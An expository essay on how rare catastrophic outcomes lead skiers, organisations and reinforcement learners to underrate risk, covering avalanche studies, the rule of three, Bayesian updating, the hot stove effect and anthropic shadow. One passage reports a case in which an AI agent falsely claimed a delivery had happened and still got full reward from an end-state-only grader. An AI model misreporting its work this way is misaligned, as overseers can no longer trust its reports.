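# How sparse catastrophic feedback teaches learners that risky actions are safe

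## What sparse catastrophic feedback is

Sparse catastrophic feedback is what a learner gets from a risky action that nearly always ends well but on rare occasions ends in disaster. For example, a skier on uncontrolled mountain terrain crosses a steep slope that the wind has loaded with fresh snow, and nothing happens. Either the slope was stable, or it was unstable and she missed the spot where she would have set off an avalanche. She usually can't tell which. Mountain guides, organisations that run dangerous machinery and AI systems that learn by trial and error can all end up in the same position. After hundreds of harmless outcomes, they may conclude, sometimes correctly, that what they do is safe.

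A skier can miss the trigger point because of how slab avalanches start. *The Impact of Avalanche Education on Risk Perception, Confidence, and Decision-Making* (2022) lists four requirements: a weak layer in the snowpack, a stiffer layer (the slab) above it, a slope steep enough to slide, generally between 30 and 45 degrees, and a trigger, which in accidents is often the victim or a companion. A skier disturbs the weak layer most where the slab is thin, and the slab's thickness can change within a few metres.

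In *Influence of slab depth spatial variability on skier-triggering probability and avalanche size*, Meloche, Guillet and colleagues (2024) simulated 35-degree slopes with this variation. They sent one virtual skier down from a random point and, if nothing released, added more until one hit a weak spot or there was no room left on the slope. Where thickness changed gradually, over 20 or 30 metres, it took a median of three to four more skiers to trigger a release if each picked a line at random, and seven to ten if each stayed beside the existing tracks. So a clean descent gives some information, mostly about the snow right next to it. Where thickness changed over 5 or 10 metres, the median was only one or two more skiers, and staying near the old tracks made little difference.

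Real slopes can also hold for one rider and avalanche under a later one. Blase Reardon of the Colorado Avalanche Information Center (CAIC) describes a video from 2 January 2012 in which a skier finishes a run on Puckerface, a steep slope near Jackson Hole, to a lot of whooping. Ten minutes later a snowboarder makes one hard turn and the entire slope fractures several feet deep. The snowboarder survived, but an avalanche on Puckerface killed another rider nearly two years later. In Tyrol on 26 December 2024, according to the regional avalanche service LWD Tirol, a party of four followed two other skiers into a very steep slope, and a slab buried and killed two of the four, a father and son. According to CAIC's *Deep Persistent Slab*, a slope with a very deep weak layer can hold for "dozens of tracks" before it avalanches.

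Still, the reassuring explanation is usually true. In *Snow Sense*, a handbook for winter travellers, Fredston and Fesler point out that the snowpack is stable most of the time, so people can visit the same place repeatedly without seeing an avalanche. This "positive reinforcement", as they call it, leads visitors to think of the place as safe, and sooner or later they go on a day when the snowpack is unstable.

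### The terms, on the skier's slope

Suppose the skier crosses slopes like this one on forty days in a winter and comes home every time. She has a *run without harm*, a series of risky actions none of which ended in disaster. Her *exposure* is the number of times, or the length of time, that she was at risk, and it is the denominator of any accident rate. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 Scottish study, cites a rate of roughly ten deaths per million ski-touring days. Even if the rate were a hundred times higher, she would most likely still come home every time.

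Suppose the skier has a rule to stay off slopes steeper than 35 degrees while there is a weak layer in the snowpack. One morning she skis a 36-degree slope and it doesn't avalanche. This is a *near-violation*, an act that comes close to a safety limit, or slightly oversteps it, and does no harm.

A *near miss*, unlike a near-violation, is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, made chance central to their definition. A later definition by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, also requires "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster". The skier who passes two metres from a thin spot in an unstable slab has had a near miss, even if the slope is 33 degrees and well within her rule. If she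 skis a 36-degree slope on solid snow, she commits a near-violation without being in danger. She can identify her near-violations by measuring the slope angle, but she will never notice most of her near misses.

A *precursor* is an observable event that happens more often than a disaster and tends to come before it. Avalanche.org's entry *persistent slab* lists two for skiers: cracks that shoot across the snow, and collapses of the weak layer underfoot. Engineers often use the word more broadly. *Understanding Accident Precursors*, a chapter in a 2004 National Academy of Engineering report, includes any situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. By that definition, the weak layer itself is a precursor, although a skier may have no sign that it is there. The narrower definition suits a question about learning, since nobody learns from an event they can't observe.

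Observing a warning isn't enough either, because a person can take it as reassurance. In *Behavior in Avalanche Terrain*, a study of illegal snowmobiling in Norway, an experienced rider recounts meeting two others who had just set off small avalanches on a hill known for large ones. They told him that the avalanches "were not dangerous that day" because they were only powder. This is a single second-hand story.

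### Kind and wicked learning environments

Experience sometimes teaches the wrong lesson, especially in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a *wicked learning environment*, where feedback is missing, late or misleading. In a *kind* environment, feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the action that produced it. Hogarth's stock example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York hospital where one physician was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician felt patients' tongues with his fingers, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because his hands were carrying the infection from one patient to the next.

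Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact. They compare the setting where someone learns a lesson, L, with the target setting where that person applies it, T. If the information in the two matches, apart from random error, the environment is kind. If it differs systematically, the environment is wicked, and they sort the mismatches by type, using a personnel manager who picks job candidates by a test score:

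- L lacks something that T contains. The manager has seen how high scorers perform on the job but never hired a low scorer.
- L contains something that T no longer does. The best graduates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed.
- L and T only partly overlap. The people the manager hired got excellent mentors, which raised their performance and made the test look better than it is. (The typhoid doctor belongs here: his own actions produced his evidence.)
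- L and T have nothing in common. The manager goes by looks, which have no bearing on the work.

For the skier, L is every slope she has crossed and T is the next one. Her case fits the first type most closely. Fatal avalanches are systematically missing from L, which Hogarth and colleagues call survivorship bias. A novice who asks veterans what they have learned can only ask those who survived. Her own forty days are also a small sample. More days of the same kind would eventually include a rare event that had been missing by chance, but more veterans' stories would still leave out the people who died. Hogarth and colleagues note that, in general, larger samples may not help when a mismatch is systematic.

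People don't correct for this mostly because they assume that L and T match. *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2016) traces many errors of inference to that assumption, which is easy to make and often good enough. Even a person who knows that something is missing has no obvious way to fill it in. A skier, for example, may not know how many unseen avalanches to allow for.

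Mannberg, Hendrikx and colleagues (2018), in *Who's at risk in the backcountry?*, apply Hogarth's term "wicked" to avalanche terrain, where poor decisions are seldom corrected and the correction can be fatal. Wicked environments can also make learners too cautious. Hogarth and colleagues list the *hot stove effect*, in which a learner who has one bad outcome avoids the option and so never finds out whether it was as bad as it seemed. A skier who sets off one small slide and gives up the mountains for good may have overestimated the danger, but she will never have the harmless days from which she could learn this. Whether learners overestimate or underestimate the danger depends on which outcomes are missing from their experience.

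### An artificial learner near a hazard

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical *reward*, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*. In the basic form, designers decide what earns reward but nobody shows the agent the right action, so it learns its policy from reward alone.

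A common test world is a small board with a goal and some cells of lava; *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses fifty of them. Take one such board and some invented numbers. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, so it has a reason to hurry. A path along the edge of the lava takes 10 steps and a detour takes 14, which makes the short path worth 90 points and the detour 86. Once in a thousand runs the agent slips off the short path into the lava, and that costs 10,000 points. The average value of the short path is then

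0.999 × 90 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 80,

so the detour is the better policy. Yet in 999 runs out of a thousand the short path pays four points more. After a hundred training runs the agent has most likely never touched the lava, and every reward it has received favours the edge. This is the skier's position.

A wrong reward can produce the same behaviour. If the designers forget to penalize falling into the lava, so that it is no worse than a wasted run, the short path is the better policy under the reward they wrote, and further training will not move the agent away from the edge. An observer who sees only the agent staying close to the lava could easily confuse this problem with rare feedback.

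Unlike the skier, the agent can fall in, restart and learn from the fall as many times as necessary in a simulation. The difficulty returns when someone deploys it outside the simulation. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey, describes agents that learn aggressive trial and error in simulations where mistakes do no harm, then carry the habit into live systems where mistakes are irreversible. In Hogarth's terms, the simulation is L, the live system is T, and L lacks the harm that errors cause in T.

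Rewards can also fail to penalize near-violations. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two recorded runs of a task in which an agent had to choose a clip and deliver it. After the system rejected the first delivery in each run, one agent acknowledged the error and the other falsely claimed that the delivery had already happened. Both later completed an approved delivery and received full reward, because the program that computed the reward checked only the final state, which the false claim had not affected.

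Ambiguity of the skier's kind turns up in much tamer places. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), which borrows Hogarth's distinction for agents built on language models, gives the case of a shop's chatbot whose customer leaves abruptly after seeing its recommendations. The customer may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided. (The paper's verdict that language models have no way of coping with such settings is a judgment on the models of early 2025, and too sweeping to carry over to current ones.)

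### Three claims to keep apart

People who worry about sparse catastrophic feedback tend to conflate three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

**The learner's belief about the risk falls too far.** A harmless crossing is some evidence that a slope is stable, so a sensible skier should lower her estimate of the risk a little. Testing this claim therefore requires a standard for how much it should fall. It also requires measuring the right belief. Dillon and Tinsley separate the risk that people feel from the risk that they calculate, and the two need not move together. Sometimes the mistaken belief isn't about the hazard at all. In *Staying Alive in Avalanche Terrain*, Tremper (2019) recalls working alone at a Montana ski area in November 1978, when he was twenty-four and considered himself an avalanche expert after several years of backcountry skiing without a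 serious mishap. He could see that conditions were very dangerous, but he crossed a thirty-foot-wide gully anyway because he thought a good skier could get across fast enough. The slab broke and carried him down the mountain. By his own account, he had judged the snow correctly but greatly overestimated himself, so a questionnaire about the danger of the slope would have missed his mistake.

**The learner's behaviour drifts towards more risk.** This can happen without any change in belief. Mannberg and colleagues asked backcountry riders which of four imaginary runs they would prefer, and which they would agree to ski if someone else in the group wanted to. Among the 333 who ranked the dangers as the researchers did, people accepted runs they rated as riskier than their favourite. These were hypothetical choices made at one point in time, so they can't show drift, but they do show a gap between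 what people think is safe and what they will do. The gap can be wider in artificial agents. Some reinforcement learners keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Others adjust the policy directly and store nothing that resembles a belief about a hazard such as lava, but they can still end up at its edge. *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain* argues that a lack of corrective feedback encourages skiers to keep making decisions that may be wrong. To test that, a researcher would have to follow the same skiers over time, record their exposure, and rule out the possibility that they take on harder slopes because they have become better at judging them.

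**Overseers read the learner's harmless record as proof of safety.** An overseer was not on the slope and has only what the learner left behind. The simplest such record is a set of ski tracks, and avalanche.org warns that tracks do not indicate stability, presumably because many people think they do. An overseer can in principle do better than any single learner by pooling many records, including those of people who died. This works only if incidents are reported, and *The Impact of Avalanche Education on Risk Perception, Confidence, and Decision-Making* notes that the vast majority of non-fatal avalanche incidents are not. With an AI system, the overseer may have little more than a log of rewards, and in the *EnvOpt* case that log would show two perfect runs. The overseer can also be wrong when the learner has made no mistake. An agent that always took the detour also has a spotless record,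 but it was never exposed to the danger, so nobody can tell from the record how it would behave at the edge of the lava.

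## Theory: what harmless outcomes should teach, and what trial and error teaches

Before anyone can say that a skier has become too confident, they need to know how much confidence her harmless crossings justify. For simple cases, probability theory gives an exact answer. Suppose that every crossing has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that the crossings are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One crossing ends well with probability 1 − p, two in a row with (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with

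(1 − p)^n.

Harmless outcomes are good evidence against large risks but do little to tell small ones apart. If a skier's risk per crossing is 1 in 1,000, she has a 74% chance of making 300 crossings without harm. If it is 1 in 100, she has only a 5% chance. So if she at first thought these two risks equally likely, after 300 harmless crossings she should be about 94% sure of the lower one. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of 300 harmless crossings is 97%, not much higher than at 1 in 1,000. If she started with even odds between those two risks, she should end up only 57% sure of the lower one.

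### The rule of three

The *rule of three* turns this into a quick upper bound. Take the largest risk at which a run of n harmless trials would still happen 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or, in logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. With ten patients, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Engineers use the same arithmetic to plan reliability tests.

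A skier with forty harmless days can put an upper bound of 7.5% on her daily risk, which is too high to reassure her. The death rate for ski touring is about ten per million days, or 7,500 times lower. To get her bound down to that rate from her own experience alone, she would have to ski 300,000 days without an accident. Almost everything she can know about a risk this small has to come from other sources, such as accident statistics or an understanding of snow.

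The "95%" usually attached to the rule means that if the true risk were above the bound, a run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the skier had reason to believe before she started.

The bound also assumes that the days are independent. Suppose her forty days fell into eight spells of weather, and that within each spell the slope would have released either every day or not at all. Then she has run only eight trials, and her upper bound is 31% per spell. The descents by Meloche and colleagues' simulated skiers were not fully independent either, because a descent right beside the old tracks tested much of the same snow again. A bound also applies only to the conditions that produced it, so three hundred crossings of gentle slopes put no limit on the risk of crossing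 a steep one.

Another complaint is that the rule is too pessimistic when risks are combined. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. For example, if 300 trials have produced neither of two kinds of accident, the rule allows a 1% risk for each, which adds up to 2%. But if both kinds are counted as a single category, the same 300 trials give a total of only 1%.

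### What the starting belief contributes

Bayesian statistics deals with the starting belief openly. The skier first writes down how plausible she finds each possible value of p, which is her *prior*. She then multiplies the plausibility of each value by the probability of what she has seen if that value were true. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Its average is a/(a + b), and it amounts to having already seen a accidents in a + b trials. After n harmless trials, multiplying by (1 − p)^n simply turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n), and the average risk becomes

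a/(a + b + n).

The estimate has therefore shrunk to (a + b)/(a + b + n) of its starting value. How far a belief about risk should fall depends on the length of the run, n, relative to the weight of evidence behind the starting belief, a + b. A learner whose estimate falls further than this formula implies is overconfident.

After the same 300 harmless crossings, three skiers can reason correctly and still reach different estimates of the risk. A skier who starts at 1 in 100, on evidence worth 100 crossings, should come down to 1 in 400. If the same starting estimate rests on evidence worth 1,000 crossings, she should come down only to 1 in 130. A skier who starts at 1 in 10,000, on evidence worth 10,000 crossings, should end at 1 in 10,300, almost where she began.

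*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make tissues visible, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused no reactions in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. But the new agent probably resembles the old one, so Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with the old risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound from the same data.

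Winkler and colleagues show that a statistician cannot avoid the choice of prior by using an "uninformative" one. Several such priors are in common use, and which one is used rarely matters when the data include many accidents, but it matters a great deal when they include none. After ten harmless trials, the 95% bound on the risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. These priors also put half their weight on risks above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent or a ski slope.

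Using the most pessimistic estimate of an error rate can make a dangerous possibility look less likely. Smith had a personal example. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false positive rate at up to 3 in 13,000, and with that figure the chance that Casey had the disorder is about 2%. With a prior based on expert advice, it is about 5%. The pessimistic figure gives the lower chance because the more often a test produces false positives, the more likely it is that a given positive result is false.

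### Clean records and competent skiers

Often the question is whether a particular skier is good at judging snow. Ebert and Photopoulou (2013), in *Bayes' beacon*, asked how much ten years without an avalanche should count in her favour. They imagined two people who each ski 30 days a year and meet five avalanche slopes a day, or 1,500 slopes in ten years. Both stay at home when forecasters rate the danger as high or extreme. Ingo has no further training and decides on each slope as if by tossing a coin. Connie trains for five years, after which only one in five of her decisions exposes her to any risk. Ebert and Photopoulou had no data on competence, so they chose these values by judgment.

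The original paper gave Ingo a 6.7% chance of triggering an avalanche in ten years and Connie 3.6%. In 2018 its authors, with Ian Durbach, reported an error in the code and revised the figures to 28% and 12%. (The correction also offers a simpler formula with parameter values of its own, and those values give back roughly the old percentages, so nobody should lean on the absolute numbers.)

Suppose that a skier needs a partner for the day and has no idea whether a certain stranger is a Connie or an Ingo. The stranger mentions that she has skied for ten years without an avalanche. Such a record is 88% likely for a Connie and 72% likely for an Ingo, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that the stranger is competent rises from 50% to

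0.88 / (0.88 + 0.72) = 55%.

Even if training did more than Ebert and Photopoulou assumed, and competent skiers never triggered an avalanche, the probability that a skier with a clean ten-year record is competent would be only 1/(1 + 0.72), or 58%, because 72% of the Ingos would have clean records too. The record's value as evidence depends mostly on how often people without the skill also have clean records.

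An accident is more informative than a clean record, though less than one might expect. In another of Ebert and Photopoulou's scenarios, a skier who is 80% confident of his competence triggers an avalanche and survives. With the revised figures, his confidence should fall only to about 63%, because people who judge snow well also trigger avalanches.

Ebert (2015), in *Know Your Own Competence*, contrasts skiers with archers. A few arrows are enough to show whether an archer is good, because an unskilled one will almost always miss, whereas an unskilled skier will almost always come home. Assuming a ten-year risk of 1 in 10 without competence and 1 in 50 with it, he finds that ten safe years should raise confidence in a stranger's competence from 2.0 to 2.14 on a ten-point scale. He advises looking at how people avoid avalanches, for instance whether they can give good reasons for trusting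 a slope. This seems right, because the model reduces ten years of decisions to a single yes or no and leaves out evidence such as a partner's account of the days she turned back.

### A sound warning that usually looks wrong

Harmless outcomes can also make people distrust a good warning. Before descending a slope, a skier may dig a pit and load a block of snow to see whether the weak layer fractures. Ebert (2018), in *Bayesian reasoning in avalanche terrain*, assumes that such tests flag 80% of unsafe slopes and 10% of safe ones. If 1 slope in 100 is unsafe, then 10,000 slopes include 100 unsafe ones, of which the test flags 80, and 9,900 safe ones, of which it flags 990. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged slopes are unsafe, about 1 in 13. People who expect a figure closer to 80% commit the *base-rate fallacy* by overlooking how rare unsafe slopes are.

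Even 1 in 100 is probably too high. Ebert supports this figure with a Canadian record of 345 avalanches in over 200,000 ski runs. He gives that as about 1.7% per run, but it is actually 0.17%. At that rate, only one flagged slope in 73 would be unsafe. Correcting the error strengthens his argument, which gets stronger as the base rate falls.

Ebert then describes a careful skier called Christelle, who always follows her test results. On days of moderate danger, when he puts the base rate at 1 in 400, she watches reckless skiers go down slopes that her test has flagged, and 98 times out of 100 nothing happens. She concludes that the test is useless. On a later day of high danger, the base rate is 1 in 25 and a flagged slope has a 25% chance of being unsafe, but she now ignores the test.

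Christelle's mistake is to judge the warning by how often it comes true. On those moderate days, under Ebert's assumptions, a flagged slope is still about 35 times as likely to be unsafe as one that passes the test. If another slope is available, she gives up very little by obeying the warning. But she would have to track thousands of descents on both kinds of slope to discover the difference from outcomes alone.

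### How trial and error values the same risk

Many artificial learners do no such counting. For each action they store a single number V, an estimate of what the action is worth, and after every try they move it part of the way towards the reward they have just received:

V ← V + α(r − V).

Here r is the reward and α, the *learning rate*, is a fraction between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the reward. Psychologists also use rules like this to model human learning, but how well they fit has to be tested by experiment.

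Consider a risky act that earns 1 point, except that on average once in 500 tries it costs 1,000. A safe act always earns 0. The risky act is worth

(499/500) × 1 − (1/500) × 1,000 ≈ −1,

so the learner ought to choose the safe one. Start V at 0 and make the learner take the risky act 200 times. The chance that no disaster happens is 0.998^200, or 67%. In those cases every reward is 1, and V climbs to 0.1 after one trial, 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after fifty. After 200 trials, two learners in three value the act at almost exactly +1.

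The risky act is better on average only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,001, the point at which gains and losses balance. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 harmless trials to bring the upper bound on that chance down to this level. A Bayesian who only wants the best average result, and whose prior is Beta(1, 499), with a mean of 1 in 500, would switch to the risky act after just over 500 harmless trials. The learner with the simple rule prefers the risky act after a single harmless trial.

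The main reason is that V doesn't represent outcomes that haven't happened yet or the number of trials behind it. If designers started V at −1,000 as a warning but something made the learner keep trying, 66 harmless trials would be enough to lift the estimate above zero. For the Bayesian, prior evidence worth 10,000 trials would still outweigh those 66.

Now let the disaster happen to a learner whose estimate has reached +1. The estimate drops to

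1 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 1) ≈ −99.

If the learner has to keep taking the risky action, each harmless trial moves V a tenth of the remaining distance to +1, and after 44 of them V is above zero again. The severity of the disaster makes little difference to this number. If the disaster took away 10,000 points, the action would be worth −19 on average, but V would still be above zero again after only 66 harmless trials.

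The effect depends on how long the learner's memory is compared with the time between disasters. With α = 0.1, the last ten or so rewards carry most of the weight, while disasters come about 500 trials apart. With α = 0.01, after the same 200 harmless trials, a disaster lowers the estimate only to about −9 but takes 231 trials to wear off. A smaller α also makes the learner slower to learn everything else, including real changes in the hazard.

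Over a very long period, V averages about −1, which is correct. But it is above zero about 92% of that time and far below zero the rest. So at a random moment the learner would usually prefer the wrong act, however much experience it had.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose instead that the learner can choose, and after a first try takes the risky act only while its estimated value, V, is above zero. The first disaster lowers V to about −99. The learner switches to the safe act, receives no more rewards from the risky one, and so never revises V. This is how the hot stove effect arises. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered the effect as an alternative to explanations based on character, because people and organisations that seem averse to risk may simply have been repeating whatever worked.

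In the example, the learner that has experienced a disaster is right to avoid the risky act, but it greatly overestimates how bad the act is. If disasters were ten times rarer, at 1 in 5,000, the risky act would be worth about +0.8 and the learner should keep choosing it. One disaster would still lower its estimate to about −99, and it would give up the act for good. Given enough time, this will happen to every learner of this type.

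*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that learners can underestimate an option even if they only try it less often after a bad start, rather than stop completely. In one example, payoffs vary symmetrically around an average of zero. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and finally averages all of them. A first average of +1 shrinks, on average, to 2/12, because ten new samples dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts have more effect on the final estimate. With a standard deviation of 1, that estimate is −0.14 on average instead of zero.

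Denrell proves that this downward bias occurs with any distribution of payoffs, provided that the learner takes more samples after a better start, and that it also occurs with updating rules of the V type. Bayesian learners, however, have beliefs that are right on average, because a rational belief already takes into account everything its holder can foresee. Even so, when the payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, most Bayesian learners end up too pessimistic, and a minority balance the average by being too optimistic by a larger amount.

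### Which error wins

Denrell's theorem and the result that two-thirds of learners overrate the risky act are both correct, though they may seem to conflict. The table compares three learners in the original example, where disasters happen once in 500 tries and the risky act is really worth −1.

| Learner | Rate the risky act above the safe one after 200 occasions | The same after 2,000 occasions | Average estimate after 200 occasions |
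|---|---|---|---|
| Must keep taking the risky act, α = 0.1 | 92% | 92% | −1 |
| Must keep taking it, gives every past outcome equal weight | 67% | 9% | −1 |
| Stops once the estimate is below zero, α = 0.1 | 67% | 2% | −32 |

After 200 occasions, the learners that are free to stop have an average estimate of −32, which is far too low, as Denrell's theorem requires. But only a third of them have estimates near −99, and the other two-thirds are at +1. With rare disasters, then, most learners are too optimistic even though the average estimate is too pessimistic, and an observer is likely to meet one of the optimistic majority. In Denrell's symmetric cases, the majority and the average err in the same direction.

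Learners are therefore overconfident early on, while the number of tries is small compared with the average interval between disasters. This is true of any learner that relies only on its own outcomes, even one with a perfect memory. After its first disaster, a learner that can stop taking the risk becomes too cautious. One that has to continue and has a short memory becomes overconfident again within a few dozen tries and stays that way most of the time. Only a learner that has to continue and remembers everything gets steadily closer to the truth, and it needs thousands of tries.

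Several things can lead a learner that has given up a risky act to reconsider it. Designers of artificial learners often add a small amount of random exploration. If the burned learner takes the risky act on 5% of occasions, it collects the 44 harmless trials it needs in about 880 occasions, then takes up the act again until the next disaster. Seeing what happens to others can also change a learner's estimate. A skier who gave up a slope after one bad slide may change her mind after watching other people's tracks accumulate on it for a season. Whether she is right to do so depends on the actual risk. Her memory of the slide raises her estimate and the harmless descents lower it, but neither is much evidence of the actual rate.

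### Disasters that remove their own witnesses

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner survives its disasters. Some disasters leave nobody to record them, and researchers have long argued about what the survivors can infer. The argument is about threats such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, where the learner is humanity and the record is geological.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors will underestimate such risks. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over a million years, each has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and intelligent life survives an eruption only one time in ten. Eruptions happen on 500 planets, and 50 of those still have observers afterwards. Together with the 500 quiet planets, that makes 550 planets with someone to read the rocks, and only 50 of them, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers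 who take the frequency in their records for the real risk will be too low by a factor of 5.5. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one, the factor is

(1 − P + PQ)/Q.

Overconfidence grows without limit as Q, the probability that observers survive the catastrophe, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past record is no guide to the probability of a catastrophe that nobody could survive. They call the part of history that observers could never find in their own past the *anthropic shadow*. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left no observers. In their view, the lack of such an impact in the record is no sign that such asteroids are rare. Estimates based on other evidence, such as telescope surveys of asteroids, largely avoid this problem.

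Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the historical record is about as reliable as it looks. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But the 1,000 planets were all assumed to have the same risk, whereas real observers don't know their risk, and their survival is evidence that it is low. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the effect of the missing eruptions.

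A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose Jack lives on one such planet, where again one eruption in ten is survivable, and thinks the chance of an eruption per period is either 50% or 10%. He finds no eruption in the one past period. Life would survive the period 55% of the time at the high risk and 91% at the low one, so survival favours the low risk by 1.65 to 1. Given survival, the rocks would show no eruption 91% of the time at the high risk and 99% at the low one, which favours the low risk by only 1.09 to 1. This second ratio is the weak evidence that Ćirković and colleagues warn about. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1, which is exactly 90% divided by 50%, the ratio Jack would use if he had watched from a safe distance and seen no eruption.

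The general reason is easiest to see in Thomas's story about a dog. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, and as it happens the dog never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence tells him nothing more about the coin. Heads correspond to eruptions and barks to fatal ones. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

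[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k.

The survival term Q^k does not depend on P, so it cancels when Jack compares values of P, leaving the ordinary formula for a coin. The model of repeated disasters by Ćirković and colleagues contains the same product, with survival as a separate factor, which supports Thomas's reading more than theirs. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, had already concluded that the naive estimate is "probably ok after all", though its author thought there was a high chance they had missed something.

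The main question is whether Jack may treat his own survival as evidence, given that he could never have observed the opposite. Thomas holds that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that the evidence they could have had is irrelevant in itself. He adds a Martian, Jill, who would have been alive to see Earth destroyed. She can clearly count Earth's survival as evidence of a low risk, and Thomas sees no important difference between her position and Jack's. Their cases do differ from Jacob's in that a fatal eruption affects how many people ever live, while a barking dog does not. Ćirković and colleagues sometimes seem to Thomas to treat this difference as crucial. Someone with another theory of how to reason from one's own existence could still disagree with Thomas on this point, but they would have to reject the evidence from survival altogether. Pointing out that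 survivors' records contain few disasters would not be enough.

Thomas accepts that survivorship bias occurs when survival decides who gets into the sample. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people whether or not the diet protects against heart attacks. If the researcher had picked ten people in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet.

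The same test works for skiers. A skier has followed herself from her first day, so her own survival is evidence, though only as much as (1 − p)^n allows. A novice who seeks out ten veterans learns nothing about the risk of death from the fact that they are alive. If she had instead followed ten beginners through their careers, each with a 10% risk of death, all ten would have survived only 35% of the time, so she could have learned something from their survival. The veterans can still tell her about the avalanches they lived through. If 28% of skiers like them get caught at some point, and one in ten of those dies, about 26% of the surviving veterans will have such a story, so their stories only slightly understate how often skiers get caught. If avalanches killed nine in ten of those caught, only 4% of the survivors would have such a story.

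## Laboratory experiments on repeated choice and near misses

Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how far a run without harm should lower someone's estimate of a risk. Psychologists have mostly used small games to measure how far it actually does. In a typical game, a person chooses repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One pays a fixed amount, and the other usually gives a slightly better result but occasionally a much worse one. The experimenter knows the exact odds and can observe hundreds of choices in a session without exposing anyone to harm.

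For decades, researchers usually gave people written odds and asked them to choose, rather than having them learn the odds by pressing buttons. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, cite a review of experiments covering 226 choices between a gamble and a sure thing of equal average value. Participants had read the odds before every one of these choices.

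Two people who face the same risk may have learned about it in different ways. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a parent and a doctor who disagree about a childhood vaccine. The parent has read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor has read the same figures but has also vaccinated many children, almost all of whom were fine.

### Described and experienced odds

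In a *decision from description*, a person reads what each option can pay and with what probability, usually chooses once, and often sees no result. In a *decision from experience*, the person isn't told the payoffs or probabilities and learns about them by pressing buttons. In one common version, called *feedback*, every press counts for money. In another, called *sampling*, people press as often as they like without winning or losing money, then make one choice that counts.

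When people read the odds, they tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this into prospect theory, their 1979 account of risky choice. They asked people to imagine choosing between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% took the gamble, although both options cost the same on average.

Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) gave people the buttons instead, with feedback after every press, and found the opposite tendency. One of their problems, borrowed from Kahneman and Tversky, offered either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. In 1979, 20% of the people who read these odds chose the gamble. Barron and Erev's participants chose it 63% of the time. They chose as if the bad outcome, a 20% chance of nothing, were rarer than it was, a pattern called underweighting of rare events.

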